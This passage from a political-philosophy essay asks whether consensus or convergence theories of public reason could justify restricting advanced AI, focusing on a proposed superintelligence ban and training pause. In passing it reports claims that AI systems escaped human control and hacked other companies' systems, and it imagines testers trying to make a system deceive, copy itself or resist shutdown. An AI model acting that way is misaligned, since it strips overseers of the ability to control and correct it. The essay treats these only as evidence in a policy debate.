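Executives might also support a restriction for reasons they don't mention. If companies could keep selling their existing models, a pause on larger training runs would protect today's leaders from competitors trying to catch up. An executive who thought the danger was tiny could want the pause for this reason but defend it to the Senate as a way to protect human survival.

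In *Motive Matters*, the political scientist Michael Neblo describes a similarly insincere person, who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people and would otherwise oppose it less or not at all. Philosophers could rule him out by defining "reasonable" to include only people actually moved by good reasons, but Neblo thinks this is harder to do within Rawls's theory than it looks. His example does suggest a way to test the executive's sincerity, by asking whether she would still want the pause if it cost her company its lead.

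An executive who fails this test is insincere, but her argument about the danger could still be correct, and senators can check it without knowing her motives. They shouldn't treat her endorsement as evidence that the danger is real, or let her write the exemptions. A small change in the size of model a rule covers could exempt her company and stop a rival, and few citizens would notice.

### Reasons that other people can't assess

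A citizen can be perfectly sincere and still offer a reason that means nothing to the people the law binds. The argument for requiring accessible reasons starts from those people:

1. When the state forces people to obey a law, it should have reasons for it that they can assess.
2. People can assess a reason only by standards they hold.
3. Some reasons for restricting AI depend on standards, such as the authority of scripture, that many citizens don't hold.
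4. So those reasons can't help to justify the restriction.

The table sorts the five kinds of reason by whether others can see why the person holds them (intelligible), assess them by common standards (accessible), and hold them too (shared).

| Reason | Intelligible | Accessible | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Yes | Mostly, since anyone can check the arithmetic and argue about the value of future lives | No, because many people are neutral about whether future people exist |
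| Religious | Yes | Not when it depends on revelation, though an appeal to human dignity may be | Only where others hold the same value on different grounds |
| Labor | Yes | Yes, since economists roughly agree on how to test forecasts about jobs | In part, since most people want fair terms of work but few have a translator's career to protect |
| Security | Yes | Yes, unless the evidence is secret | Yes |
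| Precautionary | Yes | Yes, since anyone can ask whether Gardiner's conditions hold | In part, since nearly everyone wants to avoid catastrophe but many won't give up large gains to do so |

Intelligibility is the easiest test, but people's reasons can fail it. Billingham says that a citizen can't just take another person's word that a law is justified to him, because she would then be supporting force against him without any idea why he should accept it. Billingham uses a distinction from Lucas Swaine's *Deliberate and Free* between inaccessible reasons, which rely on experiences or premises that others lack, and incomprehensible ones. If a man says God spoke to him in prayer about superintelligence, an atheist can't assess what he heard, but she can understand why it matters to him, provided it is part of a reasonably coherent view of the world.

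The evidence about AI is so technical that few citizens could find the flaw in a safety evaluation, but it is still accessible to them, according to Bellolio (2019) in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*. He takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine the idea that science is an improved form of ordinary reasoning, so people who could never carry out a study still use its underlying logic every day. For example, a bus driver who knows that a mechanic finds only the faults he looks for can understand why a model might pass its safety tests and still be dangerous.

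Secrecy is a bigger problem than complexity. If an engineer is frightened by internal results that her company won't publish, or an official by classified intelligence, other citizens can't assess their reasons by any standard. The federal review in the Act could help, but only if the new department published its findings.

Convergence theorists reply that the nurse's theology is meant to justify the law only to people who think as she does. An atheist must have a sufficient reason of her own, so it isn't clear why she needs to be able to assess the nurse's.

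Kugelberg (2021), in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, thinks the state fails to treat citizens as equals when it offers reasons for a law that some of them can't properly engage with. But he doesn't think citizens all have to judge those reasons by the same standards. A reason is "convergence accessible" if every citizen can judge it by some standard she holds, even if no one else holds that standard.

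Kugelberg's example is assisted suicide. Anna, a liberal egalitarian, opposes it because she wants to protect vulnerable people. Beatrice supports it because the Bible tells her to care for vulnerable people. They can argue about which policy is better for vulnerable people. Clare opposes it because she believes life is a gift from God and ending it early is a sin. Beatrice can argue with her about that, but Anna can only reply that she doesn't believe in that God.

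By this standard, "nobody should build a mind that people can't control" is a reason that every citizen can engage with. The minister can judge it by what Exodus teaches about dangerous animals, and the atheist by what she thinks about risk. The nurse's reason, "only God may make a greater mind", doesn't meet the standard, because the atheist is in Anna's position. Kugelberg's standard would therefore exclude it, as the usual accessibility requirement does, and he admits that the two will often give the same results.

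Congress could avoid part of the wrong that worries Kugelberg by keeping theology out of the law. If the Act declared that God reserves the creation of minds to himself, atheists would have a complaint even if they wanted the Act for other reasons. The sponsors have made no such argument. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Casar warns of a risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The nurse can accept the Act for her own reason without Congress adopting that reason. Kugelberg would still ask whether the reasons everyone can engage with are good enough to justify the Act without hers.

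### Whether citizens govern themselves together

The philosopher Paul Weithman objects to convergence on different grounds in *Convergence and Political Autonomy* (2011). He is concerned with political autonomy, which citizens have when they govern themselves as a group. In outline:

1. Citizens are politically autonomous when they make their laws together, not just when the laws suit each of them.
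2. They make a law together only if they can see it as resting on reasons that they give one another as citizens.
3. Under convergence, they may have no such reasons, and they may not even know why the others accept the law.
4. So convergence can give them laws that each has reason to accept, but it can't give them political autonomy.

In an extreme case, an official might study every American's beliefs, work out which AI rules they all had sufficient reason to accept, and impose those rules without asking anyone. Citizens would not be governing themselves, even though each had sufficient reason to accept the rules.

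The philosopher Blain Neufeld develops the objection in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (2019). He begins with Rawls's description of equal citizens who impose rules on one another "as a corporate body". To explain how a whole people could act as one body, he amends Michael Bratman's theory of how individuals share an intention. He concludes that citizens can't achieve full political autonomy under convergence. In his book *Public Reason and Political Autonomy* (2022), he argues that citizens who decide fundamental questions by public reasons avoid alienation and domination, and can enjoy a kind of civic friendship.

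Convergence theorists can reply with Bratman's original theory, which allows two people to share an intention to paint a house together even if one wants a new color and the other wants to get rid of the mildew. This doesn't refute Neufeld, who has amended the theory, but the painters do seem to be acting together for different reasons. Convergence theorists also don't have to approve of the brilliant official. Public justification is only one condition of legitimacy, and they can add that an elected legislature must pass the law after open debate.

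Quong thinks convergence also gives people too little reason to debate. He argues that citizens respect one another by reasoning together about their laws, and not only by ending up with laws that each can accept. Billingham answers that citizens may have more to discuss under convergence. The campaigner can discuss Exodus with the minister and a sick child with the translator, and any of them may change their minds, whereas a strict consensus theorist would restrict them to shared political values. Billingham also doubts that citizens gain much unity from a shared value that doesn't justify the law to them. If Congress passes the Act in the name of public safety and the nurse finds the safety argument weak, the argument doesn't unite her with the senators who believe it.

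Consensus may also give the losing side less autonomy than Weithman's argument suggests. Quong distinguishes foundational disagreements, where people share no standard for settling them, from justificatory ones, where people share the relevant values but weigh or apply them differently. He thinks the state may impose a law despite justificatory disagreement if some reasonable balance of the shared values supports it. A developer who cares about saving lives as much as any senator, but thinks the pause will lead to more deaths, would go to prison under a law that Quong counts as justified to her. It would be odd to tell her that she was governing herself. Billingham also thinks this fails to respect her, because she has no sufficient reason to accept the pause.

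Even so, citizens who know nothing about each other's reasons seem to lack political autonomy, which is worth having. This gives them a good reason to explain themselves in public. But the lack of autonomy makes the law illegitimate only if legitimacy requires autonomy as well as a sufficient reason for each citizen, and a convergence theorist will deny that it does.

### Whether a shared safety reason makes convergence unnecessary

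It may not be necessary to settle any of this to justify some restrictions on AI. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* traces public reason liberalism back to John Locke, who separated the civil interests that everyone shares from the religious disputes that divide them. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke's list of civil interests included life, liberty, health and possessions. Casar's "security, freedom, and lives" is close to a modern version of it. The nurse, the translator and the developer all want the state to protect them from death and attack. So perhaps the state can restrict AI on that ground alone:

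1. Protection from death and attack is a reason that nearly every citizen shares.
2. This reason is enough to justify some restrictions on AI.
3. Consensus and convergence theorists both allow citizens to rely on shared reasons.
4. So citizens don't need convergence to justify those restrictions.

The second step is the difficult one, because people who all want to stay alive can disagree about what will keep them alive. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that AI will be safer if developers release their models openly, partly because wide access stops a few people from holding all the power. Someone who agrees with him could oppose the Act for the sake of safety, and the translator could oppose it to protect her son's life.

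Rawls also limited the evidence that citizens may use. In *Political Liberalism* he allowed them to appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". The 20% chance of catastrophe given by the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study is controversial. Other evidence is much less controversial, if at all. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. All three companies had also promised at some point to stop or pause if the technology outran their safeguards, which suggests they accepted the principle behind a pause. Hardly anyone disputes that well-informed people disagree about whether something far worse could happen.

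A rough calculation shows how much a restriction could cost people before the shared reason stopped being sufficient. Say that citizen $i$ expects to live another $Y_i$ years, puts the chance of a fatal catastrophe at $p_i$, and thinks that a rule would halve it. If she considers only her own survival, the rule is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i\,Y_i$$

years of life to her. (This treats the catastrophe as if it would happen tomorrow.) With 30 years left, someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% should be willing to give up about a week of life for the rule. Someone who accepts the worried group's 20% should be willing to give up three years.

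On either estimate, most people have ample reason to accept federal testing of new models. Testing might delay those models by a few weeks, and few citizens would give up a week of life to avoid that. Even to a sceptic who thought testing would remove only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth about a day of life, not counting the risk of lesser attacks. The shared reason may therefore be enough for nearly everyone, though a libertarian who rejects all coercive rules would still object.

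Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a law closer to plain testing. Their bill, S. 2938 (text on congress.wiki), would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting its requirements for developers, and would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Act's review is more demanding than the bill's, because it begins at the planning stage and gives officials a veto over release. Safety could justify an official in refusing a model that helps people make a virus, but she would need a labor reason to refuse one for putting translators out of work.

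A pause could last for years, so the two estimates lead to different answers. A retired teacher who is happy with the world as it is loses almost nothing by waiting, and even the sceptics' figure may be enough for her to accept one. A developer who accepts the same figure would probably give up a week of her life to keep the work she loves. The shared reason can still support the pause on Quong's view, because a majority may act on a reasonable balance of values that everyone holds, but not on a stricter consensus view, which requires the shared reason to be sufficient for each citizen.

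Unshared reasons would persuade some people whom safety doesn't. A Catholic teacher who accepts the sceptics' figure might think that a week of life isn't worth a long pause, but that week and her concern for the dignity of work could together justify the pause to her. On the convergence view, she would then have sufficient reason to accept it. Her concern wouldn't help to justify the pause to the developer, who doesn't share it. Convergence theorists would also have to count the hospital chaplain's religious objection, which consensus theorists would count only if he could restate it in public terms, for instance as a concern for patients' lives.

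The shared reason supports some parts of the permanent ban better than others. It supports a ban on AI capable of destroying humanity, at least while nobody can make such a system safe. It also supports the bill's limits on particular dangerous abilities. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as naming the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and the capacity for AI, instead of humans, to develop new AI. People can disagree about how dangerous the second ability is, but the argument for restricting it is still about safety.

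The Act also bans any AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, whether or not people can control it. Sanders described a narrower aim when he announced the bill, saying he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". If engineers someday showed that they could control a superintelligent system, the safety reason for banning it would mostly disappear. Supporters could reply that nobody will ever be able to show this, but many informed people reject that forecast about all future science. Supporters could also argue that a permanent ban makes people safer now because companies won't spend money preparing for it to end. This is a better reply, though it supports a long ban about as well as a permanent one.

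If people could safely control superintelligence, supporters of a ban would need other reasons for it, such as the nurse's belief about God or a union member's belief about the value of work. On the consensus view, the nurse's belief can't help justify the ban, and the union member's can help only if he can defend it by values that other citizens share. On the convergence view, both beliefs can help justify the ban, but only to people who hold them. The longtermist who wants humanity to build superintelligence once it is safe holds neither belief, and she would still have sufficient reason to reject a ban she expected to last.

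## How different reasons lead to different versions of the same restriction

The nurse who believes that only God may make a mind greater than ours and the union member who fears for his job can both support a permanent ban on superintelligence, but they would write it differently. She would ban any greater mind, even one that nobody ever put to work, while he would ban software that takes people's jobs, even if it could do only one job. A convergence theorist therefore has to know which version of the ban is meant before asking whether both have sufficient reason to accept it.

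### What each reason implies about the details

Whoever drafts a restriction on AI has to decide which systems it covers, who is exempt, what would end it, and how harshly the state enforces it. The table gives the answers that seem to follow from each kind of reason. These are inferences, except for answers marked "stated", which a group has given itself.

| Reason | Systems covered | Exemptions | What would end the rule | Enforcement |
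|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Any system that could cause extinction or a permanent loss of control | None, since a military system could do the same harm | Evidence that the remaining risk is smaller than the loss from never building it | Strict enough to prevent nearly every violation, but possible for a later generation to undo |
| Religious | For the nurse, any mind greater than ours; for the evangelical letter's signers, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control (stated) | None, for the nurse | For the nurse, nothing; for the Christian and Jewish signers in Rome, agreement that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public (stated) | Punishment even when nobody has suffered harm, for the nurse |
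| Labor | Systems that replace workers, including safe ones | Military systems that take few civilian jobs | Contracts or laws that protect workers' income and bargaining power | Penalties that deter employers (stated), with little need to imprison engineers |
| Security | The most powerful models, because they could help with bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure (stated) | Defense and intelligence agencies | Reliable defenses against such attacks, or a foreign rival pulling ahead | Government testing and approval before release (stated) |
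| Precautionary | Any system whose worst realistic outcome is unacceptable | None, since secrecy makes safety harder to show | Confidence that the effects will be positive (stated) | Work stops until the developer shows that it is safe |

Protecting jobs is the reason that least fits the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Training a program that translates contracts may take far fewer than the $10^{25}$ operations that trigger the pause, so the pause wouldn't affect it, however many translators it replaced. The pause would, however, stop work on a huge weather model even if it replaced no workers.

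The most serious conflict is over the military. In their summary, Sanders and Casar forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence and mention no exemption for the armed forces. Other lawmakers want the military to prepare to use very capable AI. One bill, as summarized by BillTrack50, would have senior defense officials assess the military uses of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that equals human reasoning) and write a strategy for adopting it.

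The retired Air Force officer might reject a ban that bound the Pentagon but accept one that didn't. The longtermist might do the reverse. If exempting the Pentagon moved the most dangerous research into secret laboratories racing foreign ones, she could think the ban worse than no rule. The nurse would dislike the exemption too, but she might still accept the law because fewer people would be doing what she thinks is wrong. So an exemption that removes one citizen's reason to reject the ban can give another a new reason to reject it, and there may be no version that everyone prefers to no rule.

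Some security-minded groups have said they want something else. Brendan Steinhauser, who signed the May letter to Trump and leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow a model the government considers too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the means to do so. The officer might prefer this bill because it targets particular threats and leaves other work alone. The retired teacher, whose reason is precautionary, may think a shutdown would come too late, since an official would have to recognize the danger in time and the switch would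 have to work.

### Slogan, statute or clause

Philosophers call the problem of deciding where one thing ends and another begins "individuation". For an AI restriction, the problem is whether citizens need sufficient reason to accept a slogan, a whole statute, each clause in it, or each decision an agency later makes under it.

Agreement on a slogan is the easiest basis for legitimacy to rule out, because people are bound by the law's text, not by the slogan. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the proposal as "a permanent ban on superintelligence", and its sponsors explained the idea in terms of control. In an interview excerpt in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond human capabilities "to control it or turn it off". But the Act would also ban a superintelligent system that obeyed every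 instruction. A longtermist could have sufficient reason to accept the ban Casar described and still reject the one in his bill.

Under the sponsors' summaries of the bill, any "persons" who break the rules could face prison. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill itself reserves prison for certain company decision-makers, and individuals working without a company, who recklessly break the law. An engineer who only carries out her employer's plans might therefore face no prison term, though a reckless researcher working alone still would. If prison was the developer's main objection, she may have sufficient reason to reject the restriction as summarized but not as written in the bill.

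A single clause can also change someone's judgment. The Standard reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems during the pause. The longtermist wants a pause so that researchers can learn to control powerful AI, but some of that research involves modifying powerful models to see how they behave. Unless the law made an exception for such experiments, it could block the research she wanted the pause for.

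It is harder to say whether citizens should judge the clauses together. Suppose that, compared with having neither rule, the longtermist values the pause at $+3$ and the permanent ban at $-2$. An evangelical who wants the ban but fears that a pause would help China values the ban at $+3$ and the pause at $-2$. If these values add up, the two rules together are worth $+1$ to each citizen, so the package passes when judged as one law. But if the rules are judged separately, both fail because each is worse than having neither rule for one of the citizens, even though both citizens would prefer the package to having neither.

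Under Gaus's rule, a theorist would judge the ban and the pause separately, because neither changes how good the other is. But Gaus, as Van Schoelandt words it, compares a rule with having no authoritative rule "for that area", and it isn't obvious how broad the area is. If it is superintelligence, the ban is a separate rule, but if it is advanced AI in general, the ban and the pause may be parts of a single rule.

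A sensible approach is to judge parts of the bill together when they can't work alone. The pause depends on the new department, so those two belong together. Congress could delete the permanent ban without affecting either, so the ban needs its own justification. This would disappoint the longtermist and the evangelical, but it protects a citizen who rejects the ban from having to live under it because other people wanted the rest of the bill.

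### What citizens accept when Congress delegates

Even citizens who read the full text of the Act would not know exactly what they were accepting. The Standard reports that the new department's secretary would adjust the $10^{25}$ threshold every year. This makes sense because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If they cut the amount needed by two thirds each year, after four years the secretary would have to lower the threshold to about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations to cover the same abilities. That is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a well-funded university laboratory could afford it, so a rule that citizens had accepted for a few giant companies would then apply to graduate students too.

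The secretary could also raise the threshold. The president chooses the cabinet, and a secretary who agreed with President Trump that the danger is a hoax might raise it until the rules covered almost nothing. The pause has a similar weakness because it would end when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the jobs quickly and approving weak rules, while a Congress that liked it could prolong it by refusing to pay for the staff. The retired teacher wants the pause to end when there is evidence of safety, which a fully staffed department doesn't provide.

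Tom's Guide adds that the department could order companies to disconnect potentially dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. If every such order needed a reason that each citizen could accept, the department could hardly act in an emergency. But if citizens only had to accept the statute that created the department, its officials would be free to use these powers as they liked.

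There are two ways to make this more precise. Let $D$ be the set of decisions that the law permits the department to make, and $E$ the eligible set. A strict test requires every permitted decision to be eligible:

$$D \subseteq E.$$

A looser test asks what each citizen can expect. Let $\pi_i(x)$ be the probability that citizen $i$ gives to decision $x$, and $v_i(x)$ how much better than no rule she would find it. She can accept the delegation when

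$$\sum_{x \in D} \pi_i(x)\,v_i(x) > 0.$$

The strict test would rule out almost any agency, because any official with real discretion could do something foolish. The looser test is more practical, and under it, limits on discretion can change whether someone accepts a law. Suppose that, compared with no rule, the developer values the present threshold at $+1$ and a much lower one, which would close her laboratory, at $-6$. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the secretary will lower it that far, she expects $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$ and rejects the law. If Congress had to approve any change, and she therefore put the chance at 5%, she would expect $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$ and accept it.

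Senators Hawley and Blumenthal put a limit like this in their bill on testing advanced AI. The bill covers systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and according to Congress Docket, Congress would have to approve a rule from the secretary of energy before a different definition could apply. This is slower than letting an official change the number, and legislators might fail to act as the technology changed. But citizens can more easily foresee the range of likely decisions. If the department still reached a decision few people could have foreseen, it would be hard to claim that citizens had accepted it along with the statute.

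The Statement on Superintelligence leaves even more to later judgment. If its "broad scientific consensus" meant nine in ten scientists had to agree, slightly more than a tenth could keep the prohibition in place. If a bare majority were enough, the prohibition could end while nearly half still expected a disaster. Somebody would also have to decide which scientists to count.

The signers don't seem to agree about this condition either. In the comments Hardin collected, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council, would wait until developers and their funders "know" that such a system cannot escape human control. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he means this literally, no scientific result could satisfy him.

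Under the second condition, "strong public buy-in", the nurse and the union member could withhold their support for reasons unrelated to safety, so the prohibition could continue even after nearly every scientist thought that superintelligence was safe. The condition probably helps campaigners hold a coalition together. But in that case the state would be restraining the developer only because too few other people had changed their minds, and their reluctance doesn't by itself give her a reason to accept the restraint.

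### When a powerful system turns out to be controllable

Suppose the Act passes, and years later researchers show that they can control a system more capable than people in most fields. Independent teams try for three years to make it deceive them, copy itself or resist shutdown, and they fail. Most of the scientists who once expected a catastrophe now say this design is safe, but the Act still bans it.

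The longtermist would probably want the ban to end. By her earlier calculation, a permanent ban is better only if humanity could reach more than $1-r$ of its potential without superintelligence. If the evidence lowers the remaining risk $r$ from 20% to 1%, that threshold rises from 80% to 99%. She might still worry about who controls the system, since an obedient superintelligence could help a dictator stay in power forever. She would include that risk in $r$ too, and would want it to be low before she gave up the ban.

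The retired bus driver, who wanted the ban because she was afraid of dying, may now see the system as her best hope of living longer. The retired teacher's precautionary reason weakens too, because a catastrophe from this design no longer looks realistic. She could still want inspectors to confirm that each new system uses that design. The officer would probably want strict controls on who could use the system, and he would want his own country's forces to have it.

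The nurse's reason hasn't changed, but the union member now has more reason to want a ban. His employer would like to buy an obedient system that does everything he can do, and safety research has made such a system easier to sell.

On the convergence view, the ban on this system would no longer be legitimate, even if it had been legitimate when Congress passed it and most voters still wanted it. The longtermist and the bus driver now have sufficient reason to reject it. But Quong, a consensus theorist, would let a majority keep the ban if some reasonable balance of shared values, such as fair terms of work and preventing a concentration of power, still supported it. So consensus theorists, though they accept fewer kinds of reason than convergence theorists, may let a law stand after the reason that first justified it no longer applies.

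Part of the Act could survive on either view, since nearly everyone would still have reason to ban systems that nobody can control. But the Act's wording makes this difficult, because its separate ban on AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity might also cover an obedient superintelligence, whose owner could order it to do either. In the version of the press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors add that the new department would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence. If officials destroyed the only system shown to be controllable, a later Congress might not easily get it back.

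The evidence would convince people at different times. The first well-informed citizen to have sufficient reason to reject the ban might do so years before a broad scientific consensus, and on the convergence view one such citizen is enough to make the ban illegitimate. But there is a case for waiting longer. If Congress keeps the ban for two more years and the system was safe all along, people lose two years of its benefits. If Congress ends the ban and researchers then discover a flaw, copies of the system may already be everywhere. A careful longtermist could therefore accept a ban that lagged somewhat behind the evidence, though the translator whose son is ill may not be able to. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who backed the Act, said in a statement to the Los Angeles Times that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which leaves room for it to end.

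A variety of reasons makes a law's legitimacy more fragile in general. Suppose five groups each have one reason for accepting a ban, and each group has an independent 5% chance of losing its reason in any year. The chance that all five keep their reasons for five years is

$$0.95^{25} \approx 28\%.$$

If everybody relied on one shared reason with the same yearly chance of failing, it would last five years with a probability of about 77%. But if the shared reason failed, everyone would lose it at once, whereas five separate groups are very unlikely to lose theirs together. A ban that people accept for different reasons may therefore keep its political support long after it has lost its justification to some of them. (Many people hold more than one reason, which makes the loss of any one less serious.)

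### Why citizens should trust one another to keep complying

Even when everyone has sufficient reason to accept a law, some people may hesitate to obey it because they doubt that others will. Philosophers call this the assurance problem. Zhang (2018), in *Public reason secularism*, traces it to Thomas Hobbes and sets out Paul Weithman's version of it. Fair cooperation sometimes leaves people worse off by the standards of their own interests or beliefs. They may accept this if others do too, but not if they expect to be the only ones.

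The developer's earlier figures can illustrate this. A pause that everyone keeps is worth 2 units more to her than racing, while stopping alone is worth 4.5 units less. Assume that she is fair-minded, and so thinks it no better to cheat rivals who are keeping the pause than to go on racing with them. If she puts the chance that the others will comply at $q$, she has reason to comply when

$$2q > 4.5(1-q),$$

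which means that she must be at least 70% sure of them. Her rivals may need similar confidence in her. A pause that they all want could then fail because none of them trusts the rest.

Consensus theorists claim that shared reasons help to solve this problem. If citizens defend the pause to one another in terms of public safety, each can see that the others are committed to something she also values. They can also judge a proposed exemption by the same standard, which makes it easier to notice when someone is backing out. Under convergence, the developer may not know why a rival accepts the pause, and the rival's reason might disappear without her knowing. Zhang adds that reasoning in shared terms can make people more willing to cooperate, because they get used to looking for reasons that hold "for us together".

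Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich reply in *When Public Reason Fails Us* (2016) that talking in shared terms takes too little effort to reassure anyone. An executive who intends to break the pause can praise public safety as easily as one who intends to keep it, so a listener learns little from hearing her do it. They propose that citizens instead argue from one another's beliefs, which takes time and effort. An atheist might spend months learning what Exodus means to a Baptist congregation, and someone who didn't care about cooperating would be less likely to do that. The article's subtitle compares this to a blood oath, in which people cut their hands to show that they mean their promise.

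Zhang thinks this is unrealistic in a large country. A family of five who disagree about summering in Italy or Norway can learn what each of them wants from a vacation and find a place that suits them all. But 260 million adults can't study each other's religions and philosophies, and new ones keep arriving.

Kogelmann and Stich seem right that a speaker gives up almost nothing by saying "public safety." But their costly signal has limits in this case too, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford to hire theologians. A sacrifice is more convincing when it is large for the person making it, as Daniel Kokotajlo's was when he left OpenAI.

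Inspections could also give developers more direct assurance than talk. Very large training runs are hard to hide, so inspectors could tell developers whether their rivals were complying. Zhang objects, correctly, that threats of punishment don't give citizens a moral motive to cooperate. But a developer who needs to be 70% sure that her rivals have stopped can get that assurance from an inspector without knowing their motives.

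However, inspectors can't tell citizens how their allies will vote. The longtermist may support the Act over a narrower bill she prefers, then find that the security-minded citizens have voted to exempt the Pentagon. Because people with different reasons want different exemptions and end dates, each group has to worry about what the others will do when they control Congress. Shared reasons would reduce this worry but not remove it, since people who all care about safety can disagree about exempting the Pentagon.

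### Sunset clauses, separate votes and scheduled review

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If the ban on superintelligence expired after ten years, the longtermist wouldn't have to accept a permanent ban, and a ban that had lost its justification couldn't continue just because nobody had repealed it. The date would also give people some assurance, because each group would know how long the others were bound. But as the date approached, companies would prepare to build what the law was about to permit, and anyone who expected the ban to lapse would have less reason to obey it.

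Legislators also don't reliably renew the laws that people have most reason to keep. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, ten years after passing it, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. In 2006, Congress made permanent most of the Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire. A sunset clause mainly changes what happens when legislators can't agree. A ban on superintelligence with such a clause could end during a deadlock when the danger was greater than ever.

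Congress could end a rule when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date, but how much this helps depends on the condition. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records a Senate bill that would stop the construction of new data centers until legislation "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This condition gives an opponent little more than she already had, because Congress can always pass another act to repeal a moratorium. A condition based on evidence, such as independent testers failing for three years to make a system resist shutdown, would suit the precautionary citizen better. It would give the nurse nothing, and she would have to decide whether a ban that might end was still better than none.

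Separate votes on the ban, the pause and federal review would stop legislators from passing an unpopular rule by bundling it with a popular one. They would also let groups such as Steinhauser's support only the parts they accept. In the country of six, the citizens could pass federal review and keep arguing about the ban and the pause. But separate votes can also defeat a package that would have been better than nothing for both the longtermist and the evangelical. And a majority could still pass each rule over the developer's objection, so separate votes would reveal more about which rules people oppose but wouldn't make any of them legitimate.

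Scheduled review would do more to keep a law in line with people's reasons. Every two years, say, a panel could publish what researchers had learned about control, ask the people the law restrains whether they still object and why, and recommend changes to each rule. Congress could give this job to the board of scientific advisers that the Act already provides for. But scientists are the wrong people to decide whether the union member's concern about work is a good enough reason to keep the ban, and a panel that could change the law itself would bring back the problem of delegation. It would be better to require Congress to vote on each recommendation.

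The three remedies work best together, with the default depending on the rule. Mandatory testing, which nearly everyone has reason to accept, and the ban on systems that nobody can control could both continue until Congress repealed them. A ban on controllable superintelligence depends much more on reasons that some citizens reject, so it should expire unless Congress renews it after a review. But Congress could renew it while the longtermist still had sufficient reason to reject it, and on the convergence view the renewed ban would be no more legitimate than the old one.
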